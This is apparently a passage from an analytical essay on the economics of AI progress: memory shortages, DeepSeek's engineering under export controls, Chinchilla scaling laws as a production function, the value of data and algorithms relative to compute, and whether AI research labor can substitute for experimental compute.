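- **Changes in quality.** Nvidia lowered the published memory bandwidth of its Rubin accelerator from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and left its capacity at 288 gigabytes, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). A count of gigabytes would miss that change. Nvidia gave no reason for it, so it may have nothing to do with the shortage.

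Rationing can bias the result the other way, making σ look higher than it is. If a supplier delivers only half of an order at an unchanged price, the buyer's proportions shift anyway. The 2026 episode supports a short-run σ between memory and accelerators well below one, but it does not show whether the value is 0.1 or 0.5.

### How companies use less of the scarce input

With smaller memory stacks, Nvidia could in theory build 50 percent more accelerators from the same supply of memory chips, each with a third less memory. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of SK hynix's October call, says the company explained its customers' interest this way. SK hynix added that newer memory chips hold more data each, which would offset much of the loss. Shorter stacks make memory more expensive because every stack needs its own base chip, whatever its height. IT Home reports that memory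 in these stacks will cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabit. Fifty percent more accelerators also need about 50 percent more packaging and electricity, so a company gains little if either is already fully used.

Older memory can also substitute for newer memory. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia tested versions of Rubin Ultra with HBM4, the current generation, instead of the scarcer HBM4E. The journalist 권 (2026) reports in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* that some samples had 192 or 256 gigabytes, far below the one-terabyte maximum Nvidia had announced.

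Operators can reduce the need for memory further by using fewer bits to store each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A model with 671 billion parameters occupies 1,342 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 336 gigabytes at 4 bits. At 16 bits, the parameters need five accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or seven with 192. At 4 bits, they fit on two accelerators of either kind, though users' conversations also take up memory. In this example, lower precision can fully make up for the smaller stacks. The gain is hard to repeat because the model's answers get worse with too few bits.

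Custom chips can substitute for Nvidia's processors more easily than for memory. Google designs its own accelerators, TPUs, but Hassabis said that even these depend on a few suppliers of key components. Custom chips also compete with GPUs for packaging. Intel's EMIB-T is an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but its supply may also be limited. In October, a Morgan Stanley analyst was already asking TSMC whether it would help customers if Intel could not supply enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. The elasticity of substitution, σ, may therefore be high between two brands of processor and close to zero between processors and memory.

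Companies can generate their own electricity. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites, and Oracle chose fuel cells for a campus in New Mexico that could reach 2.45 gigawatts.

On-site generation also has bottlenecks. GE Vernova's turbine backlog and reservations had reached 100 gigawatts by the first quarter of 2026, and New Mexico regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant for Oracle's Project Jupiter. Musk said that making turbine castings in-house could bring SpaceX's power online 12 to 18 months sooner than its competitors'.

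### DeepSeek and the export controls

The Chinese company DeepSeek, one of the four firms in Whitfill and Wu's data, had to work around a shortage caused by US export controls. In October 2022, the US government barred exports to China of Nvidia's leading accelerators, the A100 and later the H100. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which kept most of the H100's computing speed but had a slower connection between the chips in a server, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. New rules stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023.

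DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training took 2.788 million accelerator-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. It is divided into many small networks called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation but requires heavy communication between chips, where the H800 is weak.

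DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending each token to experts on at most four servers. It also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate and communicate at the same time. To make better use of scarce bandwidth, it reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (15 percent) for communication, which left fewer for calculation. The slower connection probably accounts for only part of that 15 percent, since companies with H100s also use some processing units for communication.

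Other techniques saved memory. DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers, and in tests on smaller models the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers. It also recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, which saved HBM but took extra computation, and it kept a running average of the model's parameters in ordinary server memory instead of HBM.

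The largest saving came from a new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Models normally store data about every earlier token, and DeepSeek's design compresses that data. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports about 70 kilobytes per token for V3 and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 7 gigabytes of memory with V3 and 52 with Llama.

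Recalculating results instead of storing them substitutes computation for memory along an isoquant. Compressed attention is closer to an invention, because it lets a company with any mix of inputs produce more. Export controls may have prompted DeepSeek to look for it, but no one can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s. Once published, the method also helps American companies with far more chips, so it doesn't necessarily narrow their lead.

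DeepSeek's later work suggests that engineering could not fully replace training compute. In its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), the company acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than leading proprietary models because it had been trained with less compute. It planned to close the gap by using more compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

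## When a model is trained, can more data or better algorithms replace missing compute?

More data can seldom make up for a lack of training compute, because each additional piece of text takes compute to process. Better algorithms can make up for it, but some of the largest improvements so far seem to save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer with few chips gains less from them.

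### The scaling law as a production function

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. The usual formula for the loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

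loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are plain constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict text. The rest is the reducible loss. Its first term shrinks as the model grows and its second as the model sees more text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic in which the field counts compute. The formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to test it.

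One can read the law as a production function in which parameters and tokens are the inputs and a lower loss means more output. The marginal product of each input is the fall in loss from one more unit, so

MP_N/MP_D = (αA/βB) × D^(1 + β)/N^(1 + α)

Write n for A/N^α, the loss due to the model's limited size, and d for B/D^β, the loss due to limited data. Now make a small move along the isoquant. If tokens rise by αn percent and parameters fall by βd percent, the two effects cancel and the loss stays the same. This raises D/N by αn + βd percent and MP_N/MP_D by (1 + β)αn + (1 + α)βd percent. Dividing the change in marginal products by the change in D/N gives

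1/σ = w(1 + α) + (1 − w)(1 + β), where w = βd/(αn + βd)

So 1/σ is a weighted average of 1 + α and 1 + β. With the original exponents, σ lies between 0.75 and 0.78 for any mix of parameters and tokens.

The weights are equal at the compute-optimal point, where the developer gets the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Because compute depends on the product ND, a developer can trade 1 percent of the parameters for 1 percent more tokens at no cost. At the best mix this trade no longer helps, which means that αn = βd. Hence

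σ = 2/(2 + α + β)

or about 0.76. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in 2024 and obtained exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give 0.74. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the law to a different dataset and required the two exponents to be equal. Their value of 0.353 also gives 0.74.

Model size and data are therefore moderate complements. These values of σ are derived from the fitted law and are not published estimates, so they are only as accurate as the law. When α and β are equal, the reducible loss raised to the power −1/α is exactly a CES function of model size and data, with ρ = −α.

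Training a model on too little data for its size wastes compute, as a comparison of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models shows. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers then kept the number of tokens near 300 billion while their models grew. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the fitted law, limited data added 0.25 to its loss, while limited size added only 0.05. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which reduced the loss from limited data to 0.16 and raised the loss from limited size to 0.08. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. The law implies that a balanced run could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of its compute.

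*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). If the exponents α and β are equal, the ratio stays constant as compute grows. With the original exponents, it rises by about half for each hundredfold increase in compute.

### What is unlimited data worth?

The table below shows what happens when a developer starts from a balanced run, keeps the model the same size and trains it on more and more fresh text. It assumes that both exponents are 0.34. The last column gives the increase in compute that a balanced run would need to reach the same loss.

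| Tokens and compute, relative to start | Reducible loss | Equivalent increase in balanced compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 73% | 6.4 |
| 100 | 60% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 34 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 59 |

With unlimited data, the data term vanishes and half of the reducible loss remains. In balanced runs, reducible loss falls with compute to the power 0.17, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.17), or 59, times the compute. With exponents of 0.353 on model size and data, the figure is 51. Unlimited data can therefore improve a model of fixed size by at most as much as roughly 50 to 60 times the compute would in balanced runs. The maximum improvement here is a halving of reducible loss, and its size would differ on another measure of output.

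With the original, unequal exponents, unlimited data for a model of fixed size is worth about 175 times the compute, while a model of unlimited size with fixed data is worth about 50 times. Changing the exponents by a few hundredths can therefore triple the ceiling.

Data still does not replace compute, because each token in the table takes compute to process. A developer who uses a thousand times the compute on one small model gets the same result as a developer who uses 34 times the compute and scales model size and data together. If compute is fixed, training on more tokens means using fewer parameters. At the compute-optimal point, the benefit of more tokens exactly offsets the harm from shrinking the model, so a somewhat larger archive of text would not help the developer. Extra data of the same quality makes up for missing compute only when the developer has too little text for the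 compute it already owns.

Developers nevertheless deliberately train far past the balanced point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterward. Patel and Han (2026), in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, put the tokens per parameter of leading models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. Under the law with equal exponents of 0.34, reaching a given loss at 100 times the balanced ratio takes 5.2 times the training compute, but the model is 4.4 times smaller. A company with hundreds of millions of users may find this worthwhile, since a smaller model needs less compute for every answer.

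The infinite limit lies far outside anything researchers have tested. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute. The formula described the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened. The range of 50 to 60 in the table's last row reflects only the choice of exponent, and the real uncertainty is much larger.

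The best balance between parameters and data also depends on the kind of model. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to them and found that parameters and tokens should again grow at about the same rate. But for a given amount of compute, these models did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than under the Chinchilla law, and correspondingly fewer parameters.

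### When fresh text runs out

The opposite case, ample compute and scarce data, matters more as the supply of chips grows faster than the supply of text on the internet. A developer can respond by training a larger model on the text it has. If both exponents are 0.34, a developer with half the tokens of a balanced run needs a model 2.5 times as large and 24 percent more compute to reach the same loss. With a quarter of the tokens, it needs a model 15 times as large and 3.8 times the compute. With less than 13 percent of the tokens, it cannot reach that loss with any amount of compute.

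Another response is to show the model the same text several times. Each pass through a dataset is an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, to measure what repetition is worth. Up to four epochs worked almost as well as the same number of fresh tokens. After that the benefit of repetition faded, and eventually additional compute brought nothing. They described this with an effective amount of data,

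D_eff = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* a constant they estimated at about 15.4. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the unique data and sixteen epochs 10.6 times. Unlimited repetition is worth 16.4 times. A similar discount applies to parameters beyond the number that suits the unique data, so compute spent on either runs into diminishing returns.

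Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford later moved this ceiling. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), they fixed the data at 200 million tokens and set no limit on compute. With the usual settings, more epochs and more parameters eventually made the models worse, because the models memorized the text. Penalizing large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual prevented this. Training several models independently and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. Together, these changes could match the usual approach with about a fifth of the data, if both are extrapolated to unlimited compute. Most of the benefit of averaging remained when the researchers trained a single, much smaller model to imitate the group.

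Compute can thus replace more data than the 2023 formula allowed if the training methods suit the shortage. However, the experiment used a tiny dataset by current standards, and the claim that the advantage persists with trillions of tokens is a prediction from fitted curves. The substitution came from changing the training method rather than running the old one for longer, as with the team that finds a new method when its mix of researchers and chips changes.

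How much a model gains from repeated data also depends on the kind of model. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in 2025 that diffusion language models gain more from repeated text than ordinary models and overtake them when data is scarce and compute is plentiful. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, may gain less. According to the lecture slides *synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), practitioners find that repetition past about two epochs hurts these models more than dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. This is an informal report with no published experiment behind it, but it suggests that the older figure of four epochs may be too optimistic for many of the largest models, which use the mixture-of-experts design.

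Developers can also generate new text with existing models. Patel and Han did not test how well this synthetic data expands a dataset, but they consider the question crucial because, if the gains are small, the main source of progress in pre-training will run out. For skills that web text does not teach, the shortage may be of a different kind. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating.

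### Better data as a replacement for compute

The Chinchilla law includes the number of training tokens but not their quality. A developer who replaces poor text with good text can reach the same capability with less compute. Economists and forecasters usually count this improvement as algorithmic progress, because they attribute to algorithms any growth in capability that compute does not explain.

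*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. As Ho (2026) summarizes the case in an Epoch AI newsletter, developers moved from messy web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Models have changed much less. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 and differs from it in several components, but Ho finds it hard to see how those differences could make training a million times more efficient, as a tenfold gain per year would imply.

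The largest reductions in training compute come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 3 percent of its training compute. But someone had to train BERT first. Distillation lets a developer that is short of compute benefit from compute that others have already used, so it helps followers more than it helps whoever trains the largest model.

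Patel and Han compared the contributions of data and models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building models and one public dataset, and trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Because losses on different datasets are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

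If these gains multiplied, the total improvement would be 44-fold. The jointly measured improvement from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold per year. Better data and better recipes therefore provide some of the same gains, or at least their gains do not fully multiply at this scale.

The result supports Millidge for small models and multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han suspect that it exaggerates the role of data quality at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful selection, whereas a large one can absorb poor text without much harm. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, mentions a study that found that filtering helps at small amounts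 of compute, but that its advantage shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Selecting better text would then be most valuable to developers with the least compute, who most need a replacement for it.

Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms in the narrow sense were starting to contribute more. His examples were the breakthroughs that made reinforcement learning work for language models, the compressed attention in DeepSeek's models, and Muon, a new method for updating parameters during training. But he thought reinforcement learning depended partly on data, because it began to work only once pre-trained models could succeed at some tasks by themselves.

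### Do algorithms multiply compute?

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. This treats σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, as one. Under this assumption, a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one, so on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, an improvement shifts the whole curve left by the same distance. Algorithmic efficiency is defined as a saving of compute, so σ is one as long as that saving is the same at every scale.

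In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate by Ho and other researchers (2024) that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which inventions had produced this gain. They expressed each invention's contribution as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method needs to reach the same loss.

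In one set of experiments, researchers took a modern model with 3.6 million parameters and swapped out one component at a time. The model was a Transformer, the attention-based design that has dominated the field since 2017. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The older placement of the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, required 1.87 times as much compute as the newer one. An older way to encode the position of tokens required 1.44 times as much, and changing the learning rate schedule made almost no difference.

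Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to Transformers, gave an estimated total gain of 21.7-fold. When the researchers compared the complete modern model with the older design, they measured a 7.9-fold gain. Even with published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

A further experiment compared modern Transformers of different sizes with an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token after another, to see whether the gains change with scale. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The modern Transformer's reducible loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's to the power −0.067. For a Transformer without the improvements made after 2017, the exponent was −0.089, close to that of the modern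 one.

The small difference between 0.093 and 0.067 means that the Transformer's advantage grows with the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 3.6. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. A developer that lost 99 percent of its compute would also lose almost three quarters of the Transformer's advantage.

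The move from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's also pays off more at scale, because a developer who follows Kaplan's rule gets a more lopsided mix of parameters and tokens as its compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Chinchilla law instead of measuring it. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate for the compute of notable models in 2023, gives the following:

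| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's mix | 352 |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's mix | 3.7 |
| Scale-independent improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. With only 10^16 FLOP, all the listed changes together might give just a 20-fold gain. A steady rise in compute could therefore look like a steady stream of inventions, even if much of the gain came from one 2017 invention that became more useful as compute grew.

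The pace of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same design of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time. Efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant relative to a dense Transformer if the mixture of experts always halves the compute needed.

The study's weak point is how far it extrapolates. Ho, one of the researchers behind the 22,000-fold estimate, objects that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP and that the study extrapolates from them across five or more orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Better settings for large LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since few researchers have tried to scale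 them up. Across these estimates, the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size remains uncertain.

The older figure of 22,000 is no more certain. Ho acknowledges that he assumed every developer had equally good algorithms at any given time. According to a critique by Parker Whitfill, true progress could have been up to nine times slower if developers with more compute also had better algorithms.

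### Other evidence on scale

A team at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how the team followed model families such as GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek across generations and sorted the models' innovations by whether they also help small models. The team then tested several of these innovations on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale, among them layer normalization and a faster way to compute attention, together gave a gain of about 3.5.

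Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training at this size, although it became important for much larger models. For the Transformer itself, Josephson cites 10- to 50-fold gains at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative efficiency gain.

This study is weaker evidence on the central point than Gundlach and colleagues' study. It tested models of only one size, so the support for the claim that a given method helps more at scale comes from other people's papers. The 99 percent figure depends almost entirely on the Transformer and its derivatives. Josephson also mixes savings of memory and time with savings of FLOP, which are different things even though a developer may care about all of them.

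Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more powerful chips than DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, and still used eleven times as many accelerator-hours. Better algorithms therefore replaced a great deal of compute. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at scale, and a developer with a hundredth of DeepSeek's chips might have gained far less from them.

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture of experts at no more than a factor of two at any scale. Forethought's notes cite two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile because the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but either would mean that Gundlach and colleagues understated how much progress depends on scale.

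All these experiments concern pre-training, but much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks with checkable answers. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, because a model has to solve some tasks by itself before there is any success to reinforce, but no one has published a curve of the gain against compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to models that reason at length before answering was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. These models use more compute for each answer, so part of this gain comes from replacing training compute with inference compute.

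### A model in which algorithms need compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two formulas for capability. Writing A for algorithms again and T for training compute, the conventional one is

capability = A × T

and their deliberately extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Under the alternative, better algorithms raise capability proportionally as long as algorithmic quality, A, is less than compute, T. Once A reaches T, further improvements have no effect until T exceeds A, and capability cannot exceed T².

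A developer with T = 100 and A = 50, in arbitrary units, has a capability of 5,000 under either formula. Doubling A to 100 raises capability to 10,000 under both. Doubling A again raises it to 20,000 under the conventional formula but leaves it at 10,000 under the alternative. If the developer then loses half its compute, capability under the alternative falls to 2,500, and better algorithms cannot raise it. Under the conventional formula, doubling algorithmic efficiency would fully offset the loss.

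The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals one until the limit is reached, and then substitution stops. A researcher who studied a period of rapid compute growth might see only the range where σ is one, because T would keep moving ahead of A. The conventional formula would fit those data well, but the data would not show what happens when compute stops growing. If AI systems took over research and improved algorithms rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, they could soon reach the limit.

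Cunningham and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the conventional formula is wrong, because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Cunningham and colleagues also keep the conventional formula for their main calculations, though they warn that algorithms may affect capability differently from compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, a Transformer's advantage shrinks gradually as compute falls and remains substantial even in small models, whereas the limit in the alternative formula is abrupt.

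Their more important argument, a reply to the pessimistic reading, is that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large scale because compute was growing. A company expecting ten times as many chips has little reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs. If compute stopped growing, the incentive would reverse, and researchers, human or artificial, would look for ways to get more from a fixed amount. Economists call this directed technical change, and it resembles the price-driven search for new methods that Hicks described. On this view, the past bias towards large scale reflects what researchers were looking for, and a limit like the one in the alternative formula might loosen once they looked elsewhere.

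Some evidence supports the reply. University researchers with few chips develop methods for small training runs, and DeepSeek found ways around the weaknesses of its chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Large gains were therefore possible on a fixed and modest target, though data and hardware may have contributed to them. Patel and Han found a much smaller gain, 15-fold, over nearly the same period, but they measured scores on easy benchmarks instead of loss, and they do not claim that their recipes and datasets were the best of each year.

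The Transformer fits the reply less well, because its inventors introduced it in 2017 for machine translation and its advantage kept growing at scales they had not aimed for. Perhaps developers kept this design over others because they were scaling up, in which case compute affected which design they kept, even if it did not affect what researchers looked for. Even so, in a world with little compute, there might be no equally good invention for small models, however hard people looked for one. Compute also affects which algorithms researchers can discover and test, as well as how well the finished algorithms work.

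These readings have different implications for proposals to limit AI development. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so that after five years a run at the cap would achieve what had once taken 243 times as much compute. It therefore restricts research on algorithms too. If most of the historical gain depended on growing compute, the cap would limit capabilities for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But if researchers responded to the cap by inventing algorithms for small runs, efficiency might again improve at the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to provide estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several fixed amounts of compute, which would show how fast it has been improving at each scale.

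## Can more research labor make up for a lack of compute for experiments?

More research labor can speed up AI progress for a while even if a company gets no new chips. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experimental compute, and on whether better algorithms reduce the compute needed for useful experiments. Much of the disagreement is about how much compute those experiments need.

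### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu suppose that someone builds an AI system able to do everything a human researcher does, and that each copy takes c units of compute to run. A company with K_inf units of inference compute then has a research workforce of

L = H + A × K_inf/c

where H is the number of human researchers and A is the quality of algorithms. If the company employs 1,000 people and can run 100,000 copies, doubling A gives it 200,000 copies. People soon make up so little of the total that L grows almost in proportion to A. To isolate the effect of software, Whitfill and Wu hold both inference compute and experimental compute, K, constant.

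In their model algorithms improve at the speed dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ, so the growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(φ − 1) F(K, L)^λ

Growth is explosive if this rate keeps rising as A rises. Suppose A goes up by 1 percent. The term A^(φ − 1) changes by φ − 1 percent, which is a fall if φ is below one, because further improvements are then harder to find. Labor goes up by about 1 percent. This raises research effort, F, by s percent, where s is the output elasticity of labor, and so raises F^λ by λs percent. The growth rate therefore increases if

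φ + λs > 1

How s changes as AI copies multiply depends on σ. If σ is below one, research effort approaches its ceiling and s falls to zero. If σ is one, s stays at 1 − γ, where γ is the weight on compute in the function F. If σ is above one, s approaches one. Putting these values into the inequality gives Whitfill and Wu's three conditions. The example in the table uses φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5.

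| σ | s in the long run | Condition for explosive growth | φ + λs in the example | Effect of a tenfold rise in A on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | φ > 1 | 0.4 | falls to 25% |
| 1 | 1 − γ | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8 | falls to 63% |
| Above 1 | 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 | rises to 158% |

In the last row, each doubling of A takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If one doubling takes a year, all later doublings together take less than seven years, so the equation predicts that A becomes infinite at a finite date.

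Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. They consider φ + λ > 1 possible, citing a 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues, though the evidence varies between fields.

These conditions describe the long run. With σ below one, progress can still accelerate for a time if s is high enough, which in the example means above 0.75. If s starts at 0.9, progress accelerates until algorithms are 243 times better when σ is 0.83, but only until they are 16 times better when σ is 0.71. If s starts at 0.5, progress slows from the start at both values of σ. The starting weight on compute can therefore matter as much as σ.

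### An estimate borrowed from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that compute is a bottleneck. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. It now thinks that assumption is most likely wrong, because research also needs data from experiments. Of the areas of software it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI concedes that it does not show how well labor could replace them.

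Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing. It argued that at this value a software-only explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. It did not show the calculation, but the inequality above gives a similar result. With σ at 0.71 and equal starting weights, a tenfold rise in labor lowers s from 0.5 to 0.28. Growth could then still accelerate only if λ were more than 3.5 times 1 − φ, and in the example it is 1.3 times 1 − φ.

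The figure of 0.7 comes from a working paper by Oberfield and Raval (2014), *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. The version published in 2021 under the same title gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7. With equal weights, lowering the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the ceiling on the pace of research from about five times the present pace to twice the present pace.

Oberfield and Raval measured how easily factories replace workers with machines and buildings, using censuses that each covered more than 180,000 plants. Wages differ between local labor markets, while capital costs roughly the same everywhere, so they could compare how plants facing different wages divide their spending between capital and labor. If σ is 0.4, a plant whose local wages are 10 percent higher spends about 6 percent less on capital relative to labor. Productive technology might itself raise local wages, so they also used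 wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate, which leads people to accept lower pay. They estimated that σ for single plants was roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

It is higher for manufacturing as a whole because plants that use a lot of capital gain customers when wages rise. In the simplest version of their model,

σ_total = (1 − χ) × σ_plant + χ × ε

where ε measures how readily customers switch between products, and χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labor. If every plant uses the same mix, χ is zero. If some use only capital and the rest only labor, χ is one. Within American industries χ averaged about 0.1, and such shifts between plants accounted for roughly a third of all substitution.

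None of this is about research or computing. Epoch AI gave the figure as one example, and admitted that its evidence was too weak to rule out a σ of one or more in AI research. It still concluded that a software-only explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

### Davidson's replies

Forethought researcher Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI, in his note on compute bottlenecks, that the economic estimates of σ cover only small changes in the ratio of labor to capital. This is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of a bottleneck. But σ could also be lower than the estimates when labor becomes extremely abundant, so the objection does not favor an explosion.

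Davidson supports the optimistic side with a thought experiment in which unlimited AI researchers replace experiments entirely, because some of them could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He doesn't think this is feasible in practice. On fixed hardware it would also be self-defeating, because AI researchers run on chips too, and reasoning through a calculation takes far more compute than performing it. A company would do better to move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. If half of its chips already run experiments, this can at most double K, the compute for experiments.

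Davidson also relies on σ being higher in the long run. The manufacturing estimate already includes some long-run adjustment, because local wage differences are very persistent and plants have had time to respond to them. When Oberfield and Raval also allowed for new technologies, they put σ between their main estimate and one. That supports a value closer to one for AI research, but not a value above one.

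Another objection is that economists measure the effect of adding workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would make progress six times faster if everyone there were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4 (Epoch AI's σ of about 0.7), even unlimited labor could speed up research only 5.7 times. If the guess is right, either that combination of σ and weights is wrong or smarter people do something that the model leaves out.

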